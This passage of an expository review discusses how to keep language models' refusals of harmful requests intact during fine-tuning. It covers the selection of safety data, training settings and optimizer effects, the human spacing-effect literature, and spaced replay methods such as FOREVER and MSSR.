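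Replacing the model's unsafe answers accounted for most of the benefit on Llama-3. The harmful response rate was 6.28% without any safety data and 0.58% with the replacements. When Fang and colleagues instead discarded the requests that the model had answered unsafely, the rate was 4.99%. Rehearsing what the model already did well therefore helped only a little, and much of what researchers call preserving safety here is new safety training.

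In *DataRx*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion with a cleaner test. They sorted harmful requests by whether the model already refused them, and paired every request with the same one-sentence refusal. For all three models they tested, training on the requests the model had failed to refuse made it safer. Since the responses were identical, the difference must have come from the requests.

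Their selection method turns this into a ranking. It compares the model's internal activations for the supplied refusal with those for its own answer, and picks the examples where the supplied response looks much more like a refusal. With one safety example for every 100 task examples, Llama-3 had the following average rates of harmful responses over seven tasks:

| Selection | From BeaverTails | From Aegis |
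|---|---|---|
| No safety examples | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Random | 59.2% | 7.5% |
| Refusals spread over categories | 27.9% | 6.0% |
| Largest gap from the model's own answer | 13.7% | 4.3% |

The source of the data mattered more than how it was selected. Even category-balanced refusals from BeaverTails did worse than no safety data, which Zhang and colleagues blame on noisy examples in the dataset. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting BeaverTails answers as plain refusals made the dataset more useful. They also compared four kinds of example and found that refusals of harmful requests protected models better than cautious answers to such requests or any response to harmless ones.

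Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results seem to contradict this emphasis on correcting mistakes. They kept only harmful requests that the original model already refused, yet training on supplied answers nearly eliminated Mistral's harmful compliance. One likely reason is that the model saw each example nine times, in three epochs on each of three tasks, whereas Zhang and colleagues used about 100 examples once. Careful selection probably matters most when safety examples are scarce. In Pham and colleagues' results, it beat random choice by 7 points with 150 examples but by less than 1 point with 1,000.

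Preventing some failures requires safety examples on a specific subject. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four models on 1,000 examples of sound advice about keeping and sharing research data. The models then gave similar advice about the private data of app users, where it was inappropriate. A judge model rated 11.9% to 31.2% of their answers to these privacy questions as misaligned, compared with at most 2.4% before fine-tuning. This is context confusion, in which a model carries a behavior from a setting where it is appropriate into one where it is not.

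Bakman and colleagues added between 500 and 4,000 examples from a general safety dataset and, in another run, the 2,483 pairs from Bianchi and colleagues. Neither reliably reduced the rate of bad advice on ordinary questions, even when the safety examples outnumbered the task examples four to one. Adding 50 examples of good advice on users' privacy brought the rate back to about its original level. The test didn't measure refusals, so general safety examples may still protect those. But if thousands of general examples can't prevent a failure, rearranging them probably won't either.

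### How much of the loss comes from training settings

*Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning* (Kim, Kwak and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the safety loss to poor optimization choices. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on harmless data while varying the learning rate, batch size and number of gradient accumulation steps. They compared the best settings with rehearsal on randomly chosen safety examples.

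| Training | Harmful compliance after Dolly | Harmful compliance after Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 15.96% | 18.46% |
| Rehearsal | 4.81% | 9.81% |
| Best settings, no safety examples | 4.62% | 8.08% |
| Averaged weights, no safety examples | 2.70% | 3.08% |

Good training settings without rehearsal did as well as rehearsal. In the last row, Kim and colleagues used a running average of the weights during training, which keeps the final model closer to the original. They also found that models tended to be less safe when their weights moved further from the original.

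The rates above count a response as safe if it contains a stock refusal phrase. The improvement is less impressive on WildJailbreak, a harder test scored by a judge model, where the best settings reduced harmful compliance only from 57.5% to 48.9%. The model's score on harmless WildJailbreak prompts also fell, from 80.5% to 74.8%, so part of the improvement may come from a general reluctance to answer. Weight averaging kept that score at 80.0%.

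A low learning rate can also reduce task performance. When Zhang and colleagues raised the rate from 0.00002 to 0.0002, all three of their models lost more safety on most tasks, but task accuracy generally improved. Developers therefore have a reason to choose the higher rate, even though it does more damage to safety. In experiments on timing, a rehearsal schedule may look valuable at a high learning rate but make little difference at a lower one, where there is less safety loss to prevent.

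### Equal doses, unequal steps

The schedules in the running example also differ in learning rate, from an average of 95% of the starting rate over the first 50 steps to 5% over the last 50. At step t, counting from zero, the rate is

η(t) = η₀ · (1 − t/550)

Adding up the learning rates over the safety steps shows how far each schedule's safety examples could move the weights. A block of 50 safety steps at the start is equivalent to 47.8 steps at the full rate, while the same block at the end is equivalent to 2.3, about a twentieth as much. Shuffled safety examples, which make up one eleventh of the data throughout, are equivalent to 25.0 full-rate steps.

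Adding more examples at the end would not solve the problem. To reach 25 full-rate steps, the final block would need about 185 steps, or 1,850 examples, and the doses in the comparison would no longer match.

Common training recipes can make the imbalance much worse. Alssum and colleagues, like Ruellan and Benavides-Prado, lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve, which flattens out near zero. In the running example, the last 50 steps would then average only 0.7% of the peak rate, and the first 50 would average nearly 150 times as much. A warm-up period, in which the rate climbs from zero, reduces the imbalance. If it took up the first 10% of the run, as in Alssum and colleagues' experiments, the first 50 steps would average a little under half the peak rate.

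Under plain gradient descent, the effect of a safety step grows with the squared length of g_S as well as with the learning rate, as the previous section showed. If task training made g_S 4.5 times as long by the end of the run, the effect would increase about twentyfold, cancelling out the lower rate. If the task did little damage, g_S would stay short and the late examples would change almost nothing. The size of the confound therefore varies with the model and task.

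Most developers don't use plain gradient descent, either. Kim and colleagues and Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used AdamW, an adaptive optimizer that keeps two running averages for each weight: m, the average of its recent gradients, and v, the average of their squares. Leaving aside a few small corrections, it changes the weight by

Δθ = −η · m / √v

Doubling every gradient in the run doubles both m and √v, so the steps stay the same size. Step size depends on how large a gradient is compared with the earlier ones. Suppose a weight has a steady safety gradient of 0.1 and task gradients of around 1. In a safety block at the start of the run, m and √v are both 0.1, and the weight moves by the full η each step. After 500 task steps, √v is close to 1, because at the usual settings v averages over roughly the last 1,000 steps. The same safety gradient then moves the weight by only about 0.1η, a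 tenfold reduction on top of the twentyfold one from the learning rate. A weight with small task gradients and large safety gradients would show the opposite pattern.

The average m causes a different problem for short blocks. At the usual settings it covers about ten steps, so on the first step of a safety block only 10% of m comes from the safety examples and the rest from the preceding task batches. By the tenth step the safety share is 65%. Part of a ten-step block's effect therefore reaches the weights only during the task steps that follow, and that part is lost if the run ends with the block.

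Holding the learning rate constant would remove the imbalance caused by its decay, but not the one caused by the optimizer. An experimenter can detect both by recording how far the weights move during the safety steps of each schedule.

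## The spacing effect in human memory

Psychologists have varied the timing of practice since the 1880s, mostly using lists, word pairs and facts. They can do this without also changing a learning rate or the state of an optimizer.

The simplest design has two study sessions and a test:

```
first session --- gap --- second session --- retention interval --- final test
   day 0                      day 21                                  day 91
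```

Here the gap is 21 days and the retention interval is 70 days. The experimenter gives everyone the same amount of study and retention interval, and varies only the gap. Study is massed if the second exposure follows the first immediately, and spaced if time or other material comes between them.

### Ebbinghaus and the forgetting curve

Hermann Ebbinghaus (1885), in *Memory*, described experiments in which he was the only subject. He learned rows of nonsense syllables until he could recite them, waited, and then learned them again. His measure was savings, the share of the original effort that he no longer needed:

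savings = (effort at first learning − effort at relearning) / effort at first learning

If a row takes 25 repetitions the first time and 20 the next day, savings is 5/25, or 20%.

Murre and Dros (2015) repeated Ebbinghaus' experiment in *Replication and Analysis of Ebbinghaus' Forgetting Curve*, with Dros as the subject. He spent about 70 hours over 75 days learning and relearning 69 lists of 104 syllables each. The table compares his savings with those of Ebbinghaus and of Mack and Seitz, the two subjects of an earlier German replication.

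| Time since learning | Ebbinghaus | Mack | Seitz | Dros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 58.2% | 54.4% | 44.2% | 47.2% |
| 1 hour | 44.2% | 43.2% | 32.5% | 37.3% |
| 9 hours | 35.8% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 27.6% |
| 1 day | 33.7% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 31.7% |
| 2 days | 27.8% | 36.5% | 28.6% | 23.0% |
| 6 days | 25.4% | 30.9% | 20.5% | 16.8% |
| 31 days | 21.1% | 25.8% | 20.1% | 4.1% |

All four people forgot quickly at first and then more slowly. Ebbinghaus's savings fell by 24.5 points between 20 minutes and one day, but by only 12.6 points over the next 30 days. Dros's low figure at 31 days may come partly from the schedule, because he had to learn all the lists for that interval near the start and needed more time per list as the experiment went on. Correcting for this raises the figure to 13.7%, which is still the lowest of the four.

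One advantage of savings over counting correct answers is that it does not depend on how strongly the person initially learned the material, as Murre and Chessa (2022) proved in *Why Ebbinghaus' savings method from 1885 is a very 'pure' measure*. Curves based on the probability of recall do depend on this, and poorly learned material can seem to fade more slowly at first.

Ebbinghaus also produced the first figures on spacing. He learned nine rows of 12 syllables and relearned them at the same hour on the following days. The nine rows took 158 repetitions on the first day, 109 on the second and 75 on the third, or 38 per row in total. On the fourth day he needed about six more per row. In separate trials he repeated each row 68 times in one sitting, and a day later he needed about seven more. So 38 repetitions over three days were at least as effective as 68 on one day, and in both cases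 he had last practiced 24 hours before the test. He admitted that the figures came from few trials, but thought the difference too large to dismiss.

### How large and how general the effect is

Many later experiments confirmed the result. Cepeda, Pashler and colleagues (2006), in *Distributed Practice in Verbal Recall Tasks*, pooled 317 experiments from 184 articles. In 271 comparisons with equal study time, people recalled 36.7% of the material after massed study and 47.3% after spaced study. Spacing had no effect or reduced recall in only 12 of these comparisons. It raised recall by about 9 percentage points on tests within a minute and by about 14 points on tests after two to seven days. However, only seven of the comparisons tested recall after more than a week, and most subjects in the wider review were young adults.

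Some of the best-known experiments on long gaps did not keep the amount of practice equal. Bahrick and colleagues had four people relearn foreign vocabulary at gaps of 14, 28 or 56 days. Five years after the last session, recall was 36%, 46% and 60%, respectively. But each session continued until the learner knew every word, and learners forgot more words over longer gaps, so the words relearned at 56-day gaps got more practice as well as wider spacing. Cepeda and colleagues recommend giving everyone a fixed number of trials in the second session.

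The effect is less consistent for skills than for facts. According to Cepeda and colleagues, an earlier review by Moss found a benefit in over 80% of studies of verbal learning but in only a third of studies of intellectual skills such as computation. Recent reviews are more encouraging. *A Meta-analytic Review of the Effectiveness of Spacing and Retrieval Practice* (Murray, Horner and Göbel, 2025) found a robust small to medium benefit for learning mathematics. Mawson and Kang (2025) reviewed only classroom studies, with more than 3,000 learners, and found that spacing had an average advantage of 0.54 standard deviations. These results are probably a better guide to safety training than studies of word lists, because refusing an unfamiliar harmful request is more like solving a new problem than reciting an old answer.

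### The best gap depends on the date of the test

The 2006 review suggested that longer gaps improve recall only up to a point, after which recall levels off or falls. The best gap was longer when the test came later. It was under a minute for tests within a minute, and at least a month for tests after six months or more. But most of these comparisons were between different experiments, whose material differed in difficulty.

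Cepeda, Vul and colleagues (2008), in *Spacing Effects in Learning*, tested the relationship in a single experiment with 1,354 people. Each person studied 32 obscure facts online, such as which European nation eats the most spicy Mexican food (Norway), until they answered every question correctly once. After a gap of between about three minutes and 105 days, they went through the whole list twice more and saw the correct answer each time. They took the final test after a further retention interval of 7, 35, 70 or 350 days. The experiment randomly assigned each person to one of 26 combinations of gap and retention interval.

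| Retention interval | Best gap for recall | Best gap as a share of the interval | Gain in recall over no gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 3 days | 43% | 10% |
| 35 days | 8 days | 23% | 59% |
| 70 days | 12 days | 17% | 111% |
| 350 days | 27 days | 8% | 77% |

The best gaps in the table come from curves fitted to the results, and the gains compare the best gap tested with the three-minute one. A multiple-choice test gave similar best gaps of 1.6, 7, 10 and 25 days. The best gap grew with the retention interval, but more slowly, so neither a fixed gap nor a fixed fraction of the interval, such as a fifth, would suit every interval. Too short a gap hurt recall more than too long a gap, since recall rose steeply as the gap approached its best value and declined only gradually beyond it.

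Many people dropped out of the longer conditions, and some groups ended with fewer than 30 members. Those who finished and those who left did not differ detectably in age or prior knowledge. A smaller laboratory experiment had also shown the same rise and fall.

Cepeda and colleagues also fitted a formula to the recall scores, which shows why the best gap moves. For a gap of g days and a test t days after the second session,

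recall = A · (0.011t + 1)^(−R)

A = 0.76 + 0.24 · e^(−0.017g)

R = 1 + 0.092 · (ln(g + 1) − 3.453)²

A is recall immediately after the second session, and R is the rate of forgetting from then on. For a gap of 23 days, A is 0.922 and R is 1.007. At 350 days the term in brackets is 4.85, so predicted recall is 0.922 × 4.85^(−1.007), or about 19%. The same calculation for three gaps and three test dates gives:

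| Gap | A | R | Recall after 7 days | After 70 days | After 350 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days | 0.98 | 1.25 | 89% | 48% | 14% |
| 23 days | 0.92 | 1.01 | 86% | 52% | 19% |
| 105 days | 0.80 | 1.13 | 74% | 42% | 13% |

People who waited 23 days had forgotten more by the second session than people who waited five days. Two passes through the list did not quite make up the difference, so their recall started lower, but they then forgot more slowly. As a result, recall is better with the five-day gap on a test after a week, and better with the 23-day gap after ten weeks or a year. With a 105-day gap, recall started much lower than with 23 days and also declined slightly faster. The formula fits well overall but predicts poorly for very short gaps. For a year-long interval, it predicts about five times as much recall with the best gap as with no gap, whereas the measured gain was 77%.

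Additional study seems to work differently from spacing. In *Influence of degree of learning on rate of forgetting of tonal sequences*, people who heard the sequences more often recognized more of them at first, and their lead stayed the same on later tests. The extra repetitions didn't slow forgetting, whereas a well-chosen gap does. An early test can therefore show the effect of more repetitions but miss the effect of a better schedule, or even make the worse schedule look better. If safety training behaves at all similarly, a test at the end of fine-tuning won't be enough to compare two schedules for a model that will be trained further.

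### Why spacing helps

Psychologists still disagree about the cause. Under one account, called deficient processing, people pay less attention to something they have just seen, so an immediate repeat teaches them little. This fits an experiment by Hintzman and colleagues in which massing weakened memory for the second presentation rather than the first. But it doesn't easily explain why the best gap changes with the test date. If the gap affected only how much the second session strengthened a memory, the gap that produced the strongest memory would be best for every test date. Paying people to remember should also reduce the spacing effect by holding their attention, but a 1975 experiment found that it did not.

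Encoding variability theory attributes the spacing effect to context. A memory includes some of the surroundings, thoughts and mood in which it formed, and these drift over time. Two sessions close together share nearly the same context, so spacing them out covers more of the contexts in which the test might take place. Simulations by Cepeda and colleagues showed that drift alone can make recall rise and then fall as the gap between sessions grows, and can make the best gap grow more slowly than the retention interval. But the theory fails elsewhere. The same reasoning implies that people should be more likely to recall at least one of two different words if they see them far apart, and Ross and Landauer found no such benefit in 1978. Having people study an item in varied ways also often fails to help them remember it.

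According to study-phase retrieval theory, the second session helps by making people recall the first. An immediate repeat requires no recall because the item is still in mind, and after too long a gap people can no longer recall it. The theory predicts that an intermediate gap is best. Thios and D'Agostino found evidence for the theory in 1976, when longer gaps helped only if the task made people retrieve the earlier presentation. It is unclear whether the theory also predicts that the best gap is longer when the test comes later.

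Biological explanations start from the time that cells need to store a change. Smolen, Zhang and Byrne (2016), in *The right time to learn*, review experiments in which a second stimulus has little effect if it arrives too soon:

| Preparation | Closely spaced or continuous | More widely spaced |
|---|---|---|
| Slices of rat hippocampus, bursts of stimulation | No added strengthening of connections at 10 or 40 minutes apart | Added strengthening at 60 or 90 minutes apart |
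| Cultured neurons of the sea slug *Aplysia*, 25 minutes of serotonin | No reliable lasting change when continuous | Change lasting over 24 hours after five 5-minute doses, 20 minutes apart |
| Mice learning to recognize objects | Little activation of CREB, a protein that switches on genes, at 5 minutes apart | Marked activation at 15 minutes apart |

In the hippocampus, a first burst of stimulation appears to strengthen some connections and only prepare others. The prepared connections need about an hour before a second burst can strengthen them. Lasting memory also requires cells to switch on genes and make new proteins, and massed trials may be too close together to start separate rounds of this process.

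An older model by Landauer shows how such a delay could produce a best gap. The second trial adds more once the effects of the first have died down, but the chance that it reinforces the first declines with time. The product of these two quantities peaks at an intermediate gap. However, the delays in the table last minutes or hours, while the best gaps for people ran to weeks. These mechanisms can explain why an immediate repeat is partly wasted, but not by themselves why a gap of 27 days is better than one of 8 for a test a year later.

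Only the deficient processing account has an obvious counterpart in fine-tuning, where rehearsal changes almost nothing while the safety gradient is still close to zero. Memory researchers consider this account the least able to explain why the best gap changes, so a network could benefit somewhat from spacing without reproducing the rest of the human pattern.

### Widening gaps against equal gaps

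With three or more rehearsals, a learner can keep the gaps equal or make each longer than the last. Many flashcard programs are built on the assumption that widening gaps are better. Testing this requires comparing two schedules with the same total spacing, such as 5-5-5 and 1-5-9, where each number is how many other items appear between one rehearsal and the next.

*Optimum Rehearsal Patterns and Name Learning* (Landauer and Bjork, 1978) popularized the idea of widening the gaps between rehearsals. It distinguished studying a fact repeatedly from seeing it once and then trying to recall it, as people do with the name of someone they have just met. For the second kind of practice, widening gaps worked best when the number of rehearsals and the total period were fixed. Landauer and Bjork reasoned that an early first test comes before the name is forgotten, and that longer gaps then make each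 recall more difficult and more useful. However, the evidence was narrow because the final test came only 30 minutes after study.

Support for widening gaps over equal ones was already weak by 2006. Cepeda and colleagues reviewed 22 comparisons, in which recall averaged 62.0% with widening gaps and 58.6% with equal ones, a difference well within chance. Individual results conflicted. On tests three days after the last session, Tsai found 74% recall with widening gaps and 56% with equal gaps in one experiment, while Cull found 84% with widening gaps and 98% with equal gaps.

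Karpicke and Roediger (2007), in *Expanding Retrieval Practice Promotes Short-Term Retention*, explained part of the disagreement. Widening gaps gave better recall of word pairs after 10 minutes, but equal gaps gave better recall after two days, whether or not people saw the correct answer after each attempt. In a further experiment, they varied the delay before the first test separately from the pattern of later gaps. Delaying the first test improved long-term memory, while widening the later gaps made little difference. Equal gaps may therefore have given better recall after two days mainly because the first test came later.

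People succeed more often on an early first test than on a late one, so when they receive no feedback, a widening schedule gives them more successful practice. Karpicke and Bauernschmidt (2011), in *Spaced Retrieval*, removed this advantage by waiting until a student had recalled a word correctly before starting its schedule. Ninety-six students learned 24 Swahili words with their English translations. In the spaced groups, each word was then tested three more times, with widening, equal or shrinking gaps. The final test came a week later.

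| Schedules | Total spacing | Recall after a week |
|---|---|---|
| 0-0-0 | 0 | 26% |
| 1-5-9, 5-5-5 and 9-5-1 | 15 | 49% |
| 5-10-15, 10-10-10 and 15-10-5 | 30 | 64% |
| 15-30-45, 30-30-30 and 45-30-15 | 90 | 75% |

Increasing the total spacing nearly tripled recall, while the order of the gaps had no detectable effect at any level of spacing. Three tests in immediate succession produced no better recall than stopping after the first correct answer, which gave 25%. The results also did not support Landauer and Bjork's reasoning about difficulty. At the two shorter spacings, students with widening gaps took progressively longer to answer relative to the other schedules, but this pattern was not associated with better recall a week later.

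Widening gaps may still help in some conditions. Storm, Bjork and Storm (2010) concluded that the benefit depends on how easily the material is forgotten. An early rehearsal helps more if the material would otherwise be forgotten before the second rehearsal. The number of rehearsals may also matter. Averaged over 54 effect sizes, widening gaps beat equal gaps by a negligible 0.03 standard deviations, but they did relatively better in experiments with more tests. By comparison, spaced recall practice beats massed practice by about 0.74 standard deviations.

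The human data support spreading practice out, but they don't show that widening gaps are generally better, so they mostly leave open the choice between even and widening blocks in the running example. The argument for an early first rehearsal is also weaker in that example than in name learning. Every safety example supplies the wanted response, so a model that has stopped refusing a request can still learn from the next example, whereas a person tested without feedback on a forgotten name usually can't learn from the test. If widening blocks did protect refusals better, the first explanation to check would be their higher average learning rate.

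## Spaced replay schedules in neural networks

Widening the gaps between rehearsals helps people little more than keeping them equal, but two replay methods published in 2026 use widening gaps. *FOREVER* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) times replay by how far the model's weights have moved. *MSSR* (Lu, He and colleagues, 2026) times it with a formula for how quickly a model forgets training examples. Both teams found that widening gaps worked better than equal ones when a language model learned a series of ordinary tasks, such as summarization or mathematics. Neither team measured refusals of harmful requests, and their comparisons usually changed other things besides the gaps.

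### Measuring time by weight changes

Because some training steps change a model far more than others, Feng and colleagues replaced the step count with a clock called model time. At each step t they measure the size of the update,

Δ(t) = ‖θ(t) − θ(t−1)‖

which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the trainable weights. Model time is the running total since the current task began:

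τ(t) = Δ(1) + Δ(2) + … + Δ(t)

A virtual day is the model time that passes during the first 24 steps of a task. The training program replays old examples when model time reaches 1, 2, 4, 7 and 15 virtual days, a pattern borrowed from review schedules for people. Suppose each of the first 24 steps moves the weights by 0.5 units. A virtual day is then 12 units, and the replays come after 12, 24, 48, 84 and 180 units. If the updates later shrink to 0.25 units, a virtual day takes 48 steps instead of 24.

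At each replay, the program makes two passes over a buffer that holds 2% of the training data from every earlier task. With 1,000 examples per task, that is 20 examples for each. In batches of eight, a replay takes five steps during the second task and 70 during the fifteenth. A penalty also pulls the weights back toward θ*, their values at the end of the previous task:

L_replay = L_old + β · ‖θ − θ*‖²

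L_old is the loss on the old examples, and β increases when recent updates are large compared with those in the first 24 steps. At the end of each task, the method makes one more pass over the buffer and resets the clock to zero.

The clock captures only part of what Feng and colleagues wanted to measure, because each task sets its own day length. Doubling the learning rate throughout a task would roughly double both the length of a day and the total distance, so the replays would come at the same steps even though the weights had moved twice as far. The clock responds only to changes in update size within a task, such as those caused by a falling learning rate.

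In the running example, if the size of the updates falls with the learning rate, the run lasts only 11.7 virtual days. The first four replays would come at about steps 24, 50, 104 and 202, and the replay on day 15 would never happen. The last 348 steps, which account for about 40% of the model's total movement, would include no rehearsal. To use this schedule for safety examples, a developer would have to shorten the virtual day or choose different replay days.

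Model time also doesn't account for the direction of weight changes. Weights that move back and forth add to the total even if they end up where they started, and a long step does no harm to old behavior if it is in a direction that preserves it. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that update size is only an indirect sign of forgetting. They found no significant correlation (r = 0.22) between the length of a task's virtual day and how much of that task the model had forgotten by the end. But later tasks cause the forgetting, so it would be more informative to compare the distance moved during each task with the damage to earlier ones.

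### Widening, equal and shrinking gaps

Feng and colleagues compared several schedules on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. It learned 15 tasks in a fixed order, covering dialogue, information extraction, question answering, summarization and sentiment. Overall performance is the average score on all 15 tasks after the last one. Backward transfer is the average change in each earlier task's score from the end of its own training to the end of the whole sequence, so a negative number means forgetting. The last column shows the average score right after learning, which can be calculated from the other two figures.

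| Replay days | Overall performance | Backward transfer | Score right after learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 (widening) | 42.5 | −2.8 | 45.1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 (widening) | 42.3 | −2.6 | 44.7 |
| 1, 4, 9, 16 (widening) | 41.5 | −3.2 | 44.5 |
| 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 (equal) | 40.9 | −3.6 | 44.3 |
| 15, 7, 4, 2, 1 ("shrinking") | 37.2 | −7.8 | 44.5 |
| End of each task only | 40.9 | −6.9 | 47.3 |

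The standard widening schedule beat the equal one by 1.6 points. Only about half of that difference came from less forgetting, and the rest from higher scores right after learning. The three widening schedules differed from one another by up to a point. Each result is an average of three runs, but Feng and colleagues do not report how much the runs varied.

The equal schedule also covered less of the training, since its listed replays end on day 10 while the standard widening schedule continues to day 15. Equal gaps over the same period would have put the replays on days 3, 6, 9, 12 and 15. The experiment therefore changed the total spacing as well as the pattern of gaps. In Karpicke and Bauernschmidt's experiment with students, total spacing mattered a great deal but the pattern did not. A separate test of fixed intervals in the replay paper gave a lower score of 40.1, with a backward transfer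 of −5.2, though the example given for that schedule, replay at steps 24, 48 and 96, has widening gaps.

The shrinking schedule probably didn't have shrinking gaps. In the published pseudocode, the program works through the list in order and checks one threshold per training step. With the list 15, 7, 4, 2, 1, the first replay comes on day 15. The other four thresholds have already passed by then, so their replays follow on the next four steps. The model gets no rehearsal for 15 days and then ten passes over the buffer almost without a break. Reversing the widening gaps would put the replays on days 8, 11, 13, 14 and 15. If the software that Feng and colleagues ran treated the numbers as gaps instead of dates, the replays would have come on days 15, 22, 26, 28 and 29. The score of 37.2 is better evidence against a long delay followed by massed replay than against shrinking gaps.

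The advantage of widening gaps probably doesn't come from a difference in the amount of replay. Feng and colleagues say that the first five schedules in the table used the same amount. When they changed the number of passes at each replay from two to one or four, overall performance moved only from 42.5 to 42.2 or 42.6. If every schedule kept the final pass over the buffer, the last rehearsal before a test also came at the same point in all of them. However, the equal schedule left a longer stretch of training between its last scheduled replay and that final pass.

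End-only replay is harder to interpret because it comes from a separate set of tests, and the paper doesn't report how much replay it used. It matched the equal schedule's overall performance, but the model learned each new task better, reaching an average of 47.3, and then forgot nearly twice as much. Replay during a task may hold back learning of that task by pulling the model toward its old weights. A developer comparing rehearsal schedules for safety examples should therefore also measure performance on the new task, since a schedule that protects refusals may do so partly by slowing the fine-tuning.

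### What the clock and the penalty contribute

When Feng and colleagues scheduled replay by fixed training steps instead of model time, overall performance fell from 42.5 to 41.3 and backward transfer worsened from −2.8 to −3.9. They conclude that replay works better when its timing follows the model's own rate of change.

The two clocks gave similar timings, though, at least early in a task. Under model time, the day-7 replay came between about steps 140 and 180, depending on the task. A step clock with 24 steps to the day puts it at step 168, so the change of clock moved this replay by no more than about 28 steps. Changing the length of the day moves the replays much further, yet it made less difference:

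| Steps in the first virtual day | 3 | 6 | 12 | 24 | 48 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 41.8 | 42.1 | 42.0 | 42.5 | 42.3 | 41.2 |
| Backward transfer | −3.8 | −3.7 | −3.4 | −2.8 | −3.0 | −4.4 |

Doubling the day to 48 steps delays the day-7 replay by well over 100 steps but lowers the score by only 0.2 points. It is unclear why changing clocks, which shifts that replay less, would lower the score by 1.2 points. Random variation between runs may account for part of the drop, or changing clocks may have shifted later replays more than the day-7 one. Still, the table suggests that precise timing matters little as long as replay is neither very frequent nor very rare.

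The penalty had a larger effect than the pattern of gaps. Removing the penalty lowered overall performance by 2.6 points to 39.9, while replacing the widening gaps with equal ones lowered it by only 1.6 to 2.4 points. Shuffling, the usual schedule for safety examples, mixes old examples into every training step. Averaged over two task orders, it scored 34.6, plain replay at fixed intervals scored 34.7, and the complete method scored 42.1. Most of the advantage over shuffling probably comes from parts of the method other than the widening gaps, so the result doesn't show that a developer could gain seven points by moving the same examples into widening blocks.

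### Modeling the strength of each memory

Lu and colleagues start from the individual example. Their method, MSSR, gives each one a memory strength m between 0 and 1, which decays at every training step:

m(t+1) = m(t) · e^(−h)

h = (0.01 + 0.2 · d) / S

Here d is the example's difficulty on a scale from 0 to 1, estimated from its recent loss, and S is its stability, which ranges from 1 to 10. The numbers are the method's default settings. For an example of medium difficulty (d = 0.5) with the lowest stability, h is 0.11 and the memory strength halves in about six steps. With the highest stability, it halves in 63 steps.

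Replaying an example resets m to 1 and raises S by

0.05 · √(10 − S) · e^(−0.01g) · (1 − m)

where g is the number of steps since the last replay. The last two factors work against each other. Replaying too soon adds little because m is still high, but a long gap reduces the gain through the exponential term. For the medium example at the lowest stability, a gap of 5 steps adds 0.06 to S, a gap of 23 steps adds 0.11, and a gap of 100 steps adds 0.055. The best gap is about 23 steps at first and about 53 once stability reaches 5.

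This resembles Landauer's model of human memory, in which the benefit of a second trial also peaks at an intermediate gap. But Lu and colleagues assumed this behavior in their formula rather than deriving it from measurements of how a network forgets. They present human memory as an inspiration and don't claim that language models forget the same way.

A second formula sets the time between replays for the whole dataset:

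gap(k+1) = gap(k) · (1 + 0.5 · e^(−0.05k))

The gaps between replays start at 100 steps and grow to about 148, 214, 307, 432 and 600. In a 2,000-step training stage, the replays therefore come at steps 100, 248, 462, 768, 1,200 and 1,801. At each replay, the program tends to pick the examples the network has retained least well.

Lu and colleagues derive the widening gaps from the growth of S, reasoning that more stable memories can go longer without replay. With the default settings, the two formulas don't agree. The second gap is 48% longer than the first, but a single replay can raise the stability of an example at the lowest level by no more than 15%. The first gap is also much longer than the time the medium example's memory takes to halve, which is when the derivation places the next replay. In practice, separate constants produce the widening schedule, and the memory model mainly determines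 which examples to replay.

The method also reduces the share of old examples in each replay as training continues:

share(t) = 0.05 + 0.25 · e^(−0.00001t)

The share of old examples in a replay batch starts at 30% and is still 29.5% after 2,000 steps, so it is practically constant within a stage. The total number of old examples is less certain. The scheduling formulas imply that only six batches in a stage contain any, which at 256 examples per batch comes to about 460 old examples among half a million. But the pseudocode adds old examples in every epoch, so a developer couldn't reproduce the total from this description or match it in another schedule.

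### How well the MSSR schedule worked

In the shorter experiment, three models learned general instructions, then school mathematics, then competition mathematics. Lu and colleagues tested them on both kinds of mathematics and on MMLU. The widening schedule alone, without the choice of weak examples, raised the average score over fixed replay by 0.4 points on Mistral-7B, 0.2 on Llama-3.1-8B and 1.3 on Qwen2.5-7B. The full method raised it by 1.4 to 1.7 points. Qwen's largest gain from the schedule was in competition mathematics. That task came last, so no later task could have interfered with it, and the gain must reflect better learning.

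The longer experiment had 11 tasks, including news classification, reading comprehension, science questions and five levels of mathematics. The published scores average out as follows:

| Model | No replay | Fixed replay | Widening schedule | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 63.0 | 65.5 | 67.4 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.3 | 70.6 | 72.6 | 75.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.6 | 68.6 | 70.0 | 72.1 |

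The widening schedule beat fixed replay by 1.4 to 1.9 points, and choosing weak examples added another 1.4 to 2.4. Much of the schedule's gain came from ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where Llama's score rose from 57.6% to 68.8% and Qwen's from 43.2% to 53.2%. ARC accounts for about three quarters of Llama's average improvement and nearly half of Qwen's. Lu and colleagues used one random seed for all their experiments, so it isn't clear whether such large gains on one task would recur. They kept the number of training steps the same for every method but don't report how many old examples each one used.

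They also compared different patterns of gaps directly, but published two sets of results that contradict each other:

| Pattern of gaps | First table, accuracy | First table, "forgetting" | Second table, accuracy | Second table, forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 84.6% | 0.0 | 76.1% | 4.8 |
| Geometric | 87.2% | 2.6 | 77.8% | 3.1 |
| 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 | 89.1% | 4.5 | 78.5% | 2.4 |

According to the first table's caption, the 1, 2, 4, 7, 15 pattern produced the least forgetting, but the forgetting column shows the most for that pattern. The figures in that column are the gains in accuracy over fixed replay (87.2 − 84.6 = 2.6 and 89.1 − 84.6 = 4.5). In the second table, accuracy and forgetting always add up to 80.9. That could happen if Lu and colleagues measured every drop from the same starting score, but then the forgetting column adds no new information. Both tables rank the patterns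 in the same order, but their accuracy figures for the best one differ by about ten points, so they provide only weak support for widening the gaps between replays.

### Schedules found by search

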